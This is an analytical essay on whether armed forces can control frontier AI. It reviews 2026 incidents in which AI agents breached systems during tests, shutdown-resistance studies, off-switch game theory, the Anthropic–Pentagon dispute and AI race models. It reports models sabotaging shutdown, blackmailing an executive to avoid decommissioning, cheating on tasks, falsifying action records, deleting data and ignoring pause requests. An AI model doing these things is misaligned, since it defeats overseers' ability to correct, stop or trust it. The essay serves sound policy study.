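Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. CNAS points out that this reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating. OpenAI saw this happen in a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. During the run, the model tried more often to find hidden files and probe the system's limits, and training reinforced these attempts. CNAS also describes Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks became more prone to deception and sabotage elsewhere.

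None of the models in the three breaches seemed to have a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign of one, and it considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. AISI's agents were also trying to complete the task they had been given. This is evidence against the idea that AI will deliberately act against its makers, but it does little to help a commander. An agent ordered to destroy a launcher without firing across a border may start a war if it follows only the first part of the order.

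Developers can also correct bad behavior. CNAS notes that two OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2025 were especially prone to cheating, but the more capable models that followed them misbehaved less. The newest of the three Claude models was also the one that stopped. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in some respects. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders would need to run the models themselves and search the training data to find the causes. For now, the first premise seems well supported.

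#### Long tasks

Repeated attempts can make a long, unauthorised plan likely to succeed even when any single attempt would probably fail. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps in a row, but if it can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent. In July, agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

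Still, the July agents were clumsy. They blocked each other's work, ignored requests to pause and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. OpenAI says the main participants used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, which an operator could limit. The second premise is strongest for computer networks, where an agent can try again within seconds at little cost.

#### Oversight

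| Incident in 2026 | First known breach | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests the day before |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | AISI stopped the tests within an hour |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | After 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |

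In the first three incidents, nobody had an effective system for watching the agents as they worked, so these delays do not prove that the models were too clever for their overseers. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not use them in the July tests. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident.

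Other evidence suggests that more capable models are harder to oversee. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified records of their actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, though the falsifications were easy to spot and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. CNAS warns that developers who train a model not to write down suspicious reasoning may hide the misbehaviour without removing it.

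Detection was much faster by September, but the response was still slow. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. The September run continued for far longer, although OpenAI may not have classed the alert as severe. So far, the evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise, that oversight falls behind unless an organisation keeps investing in it.

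#### Irreversible actions

CNAS identifies two kinds of misalignment that could be especially hard to undo. A model might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer change it or shut it down, or a model that helps develop its successors might pass its own faults on to them. No model copied itself to outside computers in the cases Anthropic described in July. However, Hindustan Times reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records from the real company it attacked, which can be irreversible if there is no backup.

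Operators choose what a system can access. An agent that can only draft a plan can't delete a database or launch a missile. Such limits work well for many uses, but CNAS expects growing pressure to relax them, because a better model is more valuable with more access. Military systems also include weapons, whose purpose is to do something that nobody can undo.

### Whether control is impossible in principle

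The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that people can never fully control an AI system much more intelligent than they are.

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One that interprets the order sensibly waits for a safe place, and one that tries to be more helpful guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A car that decides for itself what is good for its passenger might stop at a gym. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the less control the passenger has, so Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both complete control and complete safety.

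He also argues that a system cannot comply with the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but a commander doesn't need a weapon to follow paradoxical ones.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, offers more serious support. It shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular forbidden thing. But engineers do not have to judge every possible program. They can build one simple enough to check, or limit the system physically, for example by giving it too little fuel to leave the test range. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will never do a forbidden thing, so physical limits are more useful for now.

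Yampolskiy has compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to work forever without a disaster. At a constant 1 percent chance of disaster a year, the total risk over a century would be 63 percent. But if the chance started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2 percent. Disaster is therefore inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. His claim is about systems far beyond those of 2026, so it is not evidence about whether armed forces can control the ones they have.

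### Reasons to think the danger is small

Most of these tests differed from ordinary use. Testers had removed safeguards, given the models internet access by mistake or set tasks that the models could not solve. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the intrusion, but added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The models' tendency to attack the company's infrastructure then fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the breaches it found.

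Even a hundredfold reduction in breaches may not be enough for a system in heavy use. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one run in ten without safeguards and one in 1,000 with them. At 1,000 runs a day, it would still break them about once a day. A military cyber unit might also not want the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since it would be using the model to hack. The tests with those safeguards turned off may therefore resemble military use more closely than civilian use. Armed forces also make configuration mistakes, such as the wiring fault at Volk Field in 1962.

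In a 2025 report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The later incidents are consistent with this rating, because a model can break into a company without coming close to causing a catastrophe. But the rating relied partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and newer models are more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

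OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, according to Engadget. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is a personal judgment about future superintelligence, which incident counts cannot confirm or refute.

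Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations normally give a system important powers only after it has performed reliably in less important work, so they would notice a badly misaligned system early, while the damage was still small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar measures such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to work even on very capable systems.

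Much of the 2026 record fits this view. The failures happened mostly in tests, the damage was limited, and the companies paused work and added controls. But the argument holds only if people adopt AI gradually enough to learn from small failures, and if faults appear before the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Whether military settings make misalignment more likely

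CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. Some of its reasons have better evidence than others.

War puts models in unfamiliar conditions, which is one reason they might not stay within their instructions. The 2026 incidents offer some indirect evidence for this, because many of the worst cases began with tasks that the agents could not complete by permitted means. War produces many such tasks. An officer might order an agent to find a launcher that has already left the area, or to disable an air-defence network without touching the civilian systems connected to it. A model trained to persist may do something forbidden before it reports failure. Developers are already trying to train models to stop and report that a task is impossible, and military trainers could do the same.

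An enemy will also try to interfere. The agent that accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation shows how an enemy might do this without tampering with the model. Armed forces have long experience in authenticating orders, but an agent that analyses captured documents or intercepted messages has to read text written by the enemy, which could include forged orders. A model that follows a forged order has been deceived and is not necessarily misaligned, but the commander may be unable to tell the difference in time.

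Military models also need to break some of the rules that developers usually teach. Companies train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force may want a model to withhold secrets, deceive the enemy and help to use force, but only with proper authority. The model could start doing these things without that authority. OpenAI believes something similar happened in its training runs, where agents that had learned to communicate on shared tasks began communicating when they were supposed to work alone.

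According to CNAS, however, Anthropic found that when it told models during training that a certain kind of cheating was acceptable, they still cheated but did not become generally deceptive. Clear permission to deceive in military tasks might similarly keep models from becoming deceptive elsewhere. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one involved military deception, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

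CNAS also suggests that models may learn from stories in their training data about military AI turning on its operators. There is some evidence that fictional examples affect models' behaviour, but this seems the most speculative of CNAS's reasons. Developers could filter out some of these stories.

Military use has advantages too. Classified networks are separate from the internet, many tasks are narrow, and an armed force can require its staff to follow strict procedures. Isolation would have prevented some of the breaches in 2026. But OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, so an armed force would have to test whether its barriers work.

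There is very little direct evidence either way, as CNAS acknowledges. The nuclear crisis simulations mostly measured which actions models recommended, although in Xu and colleagues' study some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched strikes. AISI's hacking tests are closer to one possible military use, but they did not compare military and civilian versions of the same task.

An experiment comparing a model's behavior in civilian and military settings would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give the same model two versions of a task, one set in a company and one in a military headquarters, with the same tools and the same forbidden shortcut, and count how often it took the shortcut in each. If the model took it in 1 percent of civilian runs and 2 percent of military runs, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting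 the difference. If the rates were one in 10,000 and two in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 runs of each.

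## Whether a system in use can be stopped or withdrawn

An agent that exceeds its instructions does limited harm if its operators can stop it in time. For that, the agent must stop on command, and the organisation using it must be able to manage without it.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by cutting their power at strategic moments. But almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

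In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how good its planned action would be. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90 percent chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A human who can tell the two cases apart will permit the good action and prevent the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The gain comes from the information in the human's choice. If lightning might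 switch the robot off at random, the shutdown would carry no such information, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e

Deferring is worth more than 4 only while the human's error rate, e, is below 5/14, or about 0.36. In Holbrook's drone experiment, participants were right only about half the time after a robot had disagreed with them at random. At that error rate, deferring is worth 2, so the robot does better to ignore the human. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

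The robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. In the table, the two payoffs stay the same and only the robot's estimate of the danger changes.

| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of going ahead | Deferring pays while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 36% |
| 5% | 7 | 21% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 0.5% |

These limits depend on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. A targeting system that has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher could be 99.9 percent sure it is right, and would then have reason to overrule any officer who errs more than once in 200 decisions. Delay also reduces the value of deferring. In the original example, deferring to a perfect human gains 5, so the robot should not wait if waiting would lose more than that, perhaps because the target will escape.

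Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human error, and calls the patterns in the original paper typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot and a human who each know things the other doesn't. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the robot's best policy is sometimes to avoid being switched off. This version fits military systems better, because they often receive data that their operators have no time to look at.

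Frontier models may not behave like the robot in any of these games. The robot's only goal is what the human wants, and it knows that it is uncertain what that is and calculates the best choice. Developers train models on examples and rewards, and nobody can check that the resulting model has this goal or this uncertainty. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may treat a stop command as an obstacle. Training could also produce a model that stops out of habit, even when it is certain that the human is wrong. The game shows that accepting an off switch can be rational, but finding out what a particular model does requires testing it.

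### What shutdown tests have found

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in seven of 100. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when told not to. CNAS also singles out Grok 4 for a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. In an Anthropic experiment published in June 2025, leading models in a simulated company regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being decommissioned.

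Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's first result and attributed it to unclear instructions. The models had been told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the researchers told them that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in those models. It is less reassuring for a commander, because military orders often conflict and nobody can rank them all in advance.

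Critics of the blackmail experiment called its scenarios unrealistic. CNAS considers this criticism reasonable and notes that misbehaviour in actual use has so far been milder than in experiments. It adds that a failure in a contrived scenario still limits the assurance a developer can give about how the system will behave in less contrived ones.

In a small test in early 2026, Palisade put Grok 4 in charge of a robot dog and reported that the model interfered with shutdown in three of ten physical trials. The hacking incidents of 2026 were a more realistic test. Agents had already broken several rules, but OpenAI and AISI could still end the runs once they decided to, because they controlled the computers the models ran on and did not need the models to cooperate. A model can sabotage a shutdown switch only if it can reach it, which is a strong argument for keeping the switch outside the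 system it shuts down.

### When stopping costs too much

An external switch is of little use if an organisation depends on the system so heavily that nobody dares to press it. If the software also carries data from sensors to headquarters, switching it off leaves officers without the information they need to work by hand. Staff who have not drawn up a target list for two years will be slow and make mistakes. The old software may be gone, and a replacement may need months of security checks. Some operations can't pause because aircraft are already in the air or troops are under fire.

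Suppose a headquarters processes 340 targets a day with its software, about the rate at which US forces struck targets in Iran, and could process 100 a day without it. A three-day shutdown to investigate a suspected fault would leave 720 targets waiting. The commander would know the size of that backlog exactly but could only guess how much harm the fault might do.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. Engineers try to give a machine a safe state, a condition it can enter when something goes wrong. A train's safe state is standing still with the brakes on. An air-defence battery under attack has no safe state, because holding fire can leave people undefended. Patriot batteries killed three airmen in Iraq in 2003 by firing when they should not have, but 28 soldiers died at Dhahran in 1991 because a battery did not fire.

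Whether to switch off a faulty air-defense battery depends on the threat at that moment. Suppose the battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. If it is off, there is a 1 in 100 chance each hour that a missile it would have stopped kills 28 people. The expected deaths are then 0.002 an hour with the battery on and 0.28 with it off, or 140 times as many. In a quiet week, the chance of such a missile strike might be only 1 in 100,000 an hour. Expected deaths with the battery off would then fall to 0.00028 an hour, and switching it off would be the safer choice. The two options carry equal risk when the chance of a strike is about 1 in 14,000 an hour.

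A battery that fires only on its crew's command is often better than one left on automatic or switched off, provided the crew has practised. An enemy may learn which faults make a crew switch its system off, and imitate one just before an attack.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The best-documented attempt to withdraw a frontier model from an armed force began with a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In February 2026 it was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

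In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

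#### What each side argued

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei left open the later use of autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, he said they might prove critical to national defence and had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

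The department's main argument was that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces use what they buy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. An Anthropic executive had already asked another contractor about Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

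Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of the department's case. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. The company could not see the department's prompts, and its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The department then dropped its argument that Anthropic might suddenly shut a model down, and said instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Anthropic could influence future versions because it trained the models, but the department and its contractors test each new version before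 using it, and other suppliers could tamper with an update too.

#### From the order to the last use

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of Defense and others. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

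Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked it the same day. The Department of Defense, which was about to go to war with Iran, continued to use it, including through Maven.

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that three weeks later, some users were delaying the change and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Staff had gone back to doing some data searches by hand in Excel. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The head of one contractor, RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and some come from people who liked Claude and opposed the order.

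By 1 May, the department had raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The 180 days ran out at the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ten days later the department was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October. After a court ruled in its favour on 25 September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

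The withdrawal took more than six months, although the supplier had offered to help and several competitors wanted the work. The department was not moving as fast as it could, so it might have removed Claude much sooner if it had found a dangerous fault. But it would then have had to fight the first weeks of a war without software its staff relied on. The department would find it even harder to avoid a flaw that all eight suppliers' models shared.

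Continued use is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an urgent threat. The California court noted that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. The department could reply that removing Claude suddenly in wartime was riskier than keeping it for six months. If so, the department depended on a supplier it said it could not trust.

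#### The court cases

The government used two different laws against Anthropic, which led to two cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, first in a preliminary ruling on 26 March and then in a full one on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found the designation unlawful because the law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier.

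The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court contrasted a limited financial risk to one company with judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

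According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

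Both rulings stand for now. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

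### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours after Hegseth's post. The company listed limits that resembled Anthropic's, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It said it would enforce that ban by running its models only in data centres, not on the weapons. It also said it would run classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model. The agreement requires human control "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the department can change part of the limit by changing its own policy.

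On paper, this gives OpenAI more technical means than Anthropic had. The military version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. According to Transformer, a source who knew about the negotiations told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block anything the government considered lawful. If so, OpenAI has no right to use its technical controls in those cases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

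Keeping the model in a data centre makes it easier to stop, because whoever runs the data centre can cut the connection, but it does much less to keep the model out of autonomous attacks. Anthropic rejected the distinction between running a model in a data centre and running it on a drone, because networks can link the two. A model in a data centre could choose the area, rank the targets and assign the drones, while a small program on each drone made the final identification. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was describing a competitor's contract. The full contract was not public when OpenAI announced it, so outsiders could not tell which decisions a person had to approve.

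### Who should hold the switch

A commander can stop a system faster than anyone else and knows what the mission would lose without it. But pressure to complete the mission gives the commander reason to keep a doubtful system running, and the commander sees only part of the system's record. If the same model makes the same mistake once at each of 20 headquarters, each commander may dismiss it as an isolated error.

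The government can see all 20 cases if the headquarters report them, and it has the legal authority to withdraw the model everywhere. But it acts more slowly, as the phase-out of Claude showed. It may also use its power for reasons unrelated to safety, as the California court found it had.

The developer knows the most about how the model was trained and may learn of a flaw first, from its own tests or from another customer. But it knows much less about the battlefield, and it is not an elected body. If a company could switch off a model during an operation, a hacker who broke into the company might also be able to. The department therefore had good reason not to want such a switch, but Anthropic didn't have one and didn't need one to enforce its contract.

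Commanders should be able to stop a system in use, and the government should be able to withdraw it from all commanders. A developer should be able to refuse in advance to supply a model for a task it considers unsafe, and should have to warn the department about faults it finds later. Whether a model can reliably select targets is largely a technical question, and the developer has much of the evidence, so its judgment deserves more weight there than on whether surveillance should be legal. Legislators and courts should decide what surveillance is legal, although Anthropic reasonably argues that the law may be out of date.

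This division works only if a developer can admit a model's limits without being punished. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They are asking the court to reverse its decision and may overstate the effect, since OpenAI also announced limits and got a contract. But a supplier that has watched the dispute may well hesitate to tell the department that its model isn't ready, and the department would then have to find the fault itself.

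## How military pressure affects control

Even when an armed force knows that a system isn't ready, it may field it anyway, because it expects a rival to profit from any delay. The argument that this pressure makes severe failures more likely goes as follows:

1. The side that fields a capable AI system earlier gains a military advantage.
2. Assurance, the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, costs time or performance.
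3. Neither side can verify that the other is holding back.
4. Rare failures give no warning until they happen, so cutting assurance seems to cost nothing.
5. Each side therefore fields its systems with less assurance than it would choose if it could count on its rival to wait too.

Two governments could both prefer a year of extra testing and still skip it, even if neither is reckless, because each fears that the other will.

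### A mathematical model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this kind of reasoning into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but say it can apply to other technology races where the first to finish gains a large advantage.

Each of n teams has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

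A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. It also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

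s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, s is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither team gains anything by this. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but half of the victories now end in disaster.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, again with μ = 1. At that value, a team with no ability could match the best possible team by dropping every precaution, if the other team took them all.

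| Teams | Hostility (e) | Disaster if teams know nobody's ability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Knowing abilities raises it compared with knowing nothing, but the effect of learning about rivals depends on how hostile the teams are. At half hostility, two teams that know each other's ability are safer than two that know only their own. This is because a team that knows only its own ability cuts precautions whenever that ability is low, while a leader that also knows its rival's ability cuts them only if the rival is close behind. At full hostility this advantage disappears, and if ability counts for more than it does in the table, public knowledge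 of abilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn about each other's ability but not each other's precautions, and there are no inspectors who could check those precautions. The model therefore doesn't show whether governments should open their testing to each other, though people sometimes take it to show that openness between rivals is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement would need.

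#### Limits of the model for armed forces

The model has a single race with one winner and one possible disaster. Armed forces field many systems over decades, and a lead in any of them may last only months, so they have less to gain from taking a risk on any one system and more chances to learn from small failures.

In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A drone that attacks its own troops mainly harms the force that fielded it, which gives that force a reason to be careful whatever its rival does. But if a targeting error kills civilians in another country, the force that made the error suffers only part of the harm, and it may take too little care even without a race.

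The formula c − s also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's *AI arms race* page objected that systems need some safety to work in the real world. This is often true of weapons. For example, software that can tell a bus from a missile launcher is both safer and more useful.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out hostility levels above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government that expects defeat to destroy its country might come close to that preference. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas no armed force can measure the risk of a very rare failure. The model helps to explain why hostility matters, but its percentages are not forecasts.

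### What an early lead is worth

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that AI can bring a quick advantage. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last seconds before a strike. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that drones able to finish the approach by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. These figures are estimates from people involved in the war, but a commander would find even half that improvement hard to refuse.

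Leads of this kind don't last long. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, and Ukraine soon did the same. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets on its own. This claim comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't show how well the drone worked.

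Both armies can also learn quickly from failure, because the drones are usually cheap and a crew knows within minutes if one has missed. They cannot learn as quickly from failures in software that helps a headquarters interpret an enemy's intentions. The Ukrainian evidence therefore supports rapid fielding of small drones much more strongly than rapid fielding of command systems.

According to CNAS, China's armed forces have been looking to use language models throughout their command and intelligence systems as Chinese models improve. Chinese experts seem less confident than this suggests. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts saw several technical obstacles to using AI in war. His colleague Ryan Fedasiuk found in 2020 that Chinese writers also worried about unintended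 escalation. These articles don't show what commanders are fielding, and I know of no Chinese or Russian audit comparable to the American ones described below.

 If American leaders overestimate China's progress, they will feel the pressure of a close race when they could afford more care.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely an armed force adopts a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, a force whose staff can use their current model loses little by receiving a new one a few months late.

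### What assurance costs

An armed force cannot have a model that is both the newest available and thoroughly tested for rare failures. Current American policy aims to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of serious errors is low can take most of a year, and by then the supplier will probably have released several newer versions.

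Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones, and finding them early can save time. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. It recommended, among other things, that programs involve testers in planning and test repeatedly as the design changes. The Department of Defense fully agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to a GAO presentation.

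ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also holds that responsible practices make faster adoption possible. One reason to believe this, from Kane and Chaudhry, is that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has determined how it fails, so a system that arrives in 30 days may go unused. This weakens the premise that assurance always slows adoption, but the argument doesn't apply to failures too rare for operators to notice.

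### Hidden restraint and silent failures

Verification is harder for software than for most weapons. A government could show inspectors a cautious version of a targeting program and load a different one after they left. Outsiders can still see some signs of restraint, such as laws, budgets, the size of a testing office and published test results. These signs are weak evidence about any one system, but a government that cuts them back gives its rivals less reason for restraint.

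A military can have reason to show restraint even when it can't verify that its rivals are doing the same. If an untested air-defence battery is likely to shoot down its owner's aircraft, the owner should test it even if the enemy tests nothing. The race argument applies only when the user gains most of the advantage and other people share the harm, or when the harm is too unlikely to influence a commander. AI advice in a crisis with another nuclear power meets both conditions.

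Rare failures can give warning, as the aborted boarding of the Chinese ship and the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. But a near miss helps only if somebody reports it and somebody else has the time and authority to act on it. American policy since 2025 has strained several parts of that process.

### Pressure before fielding

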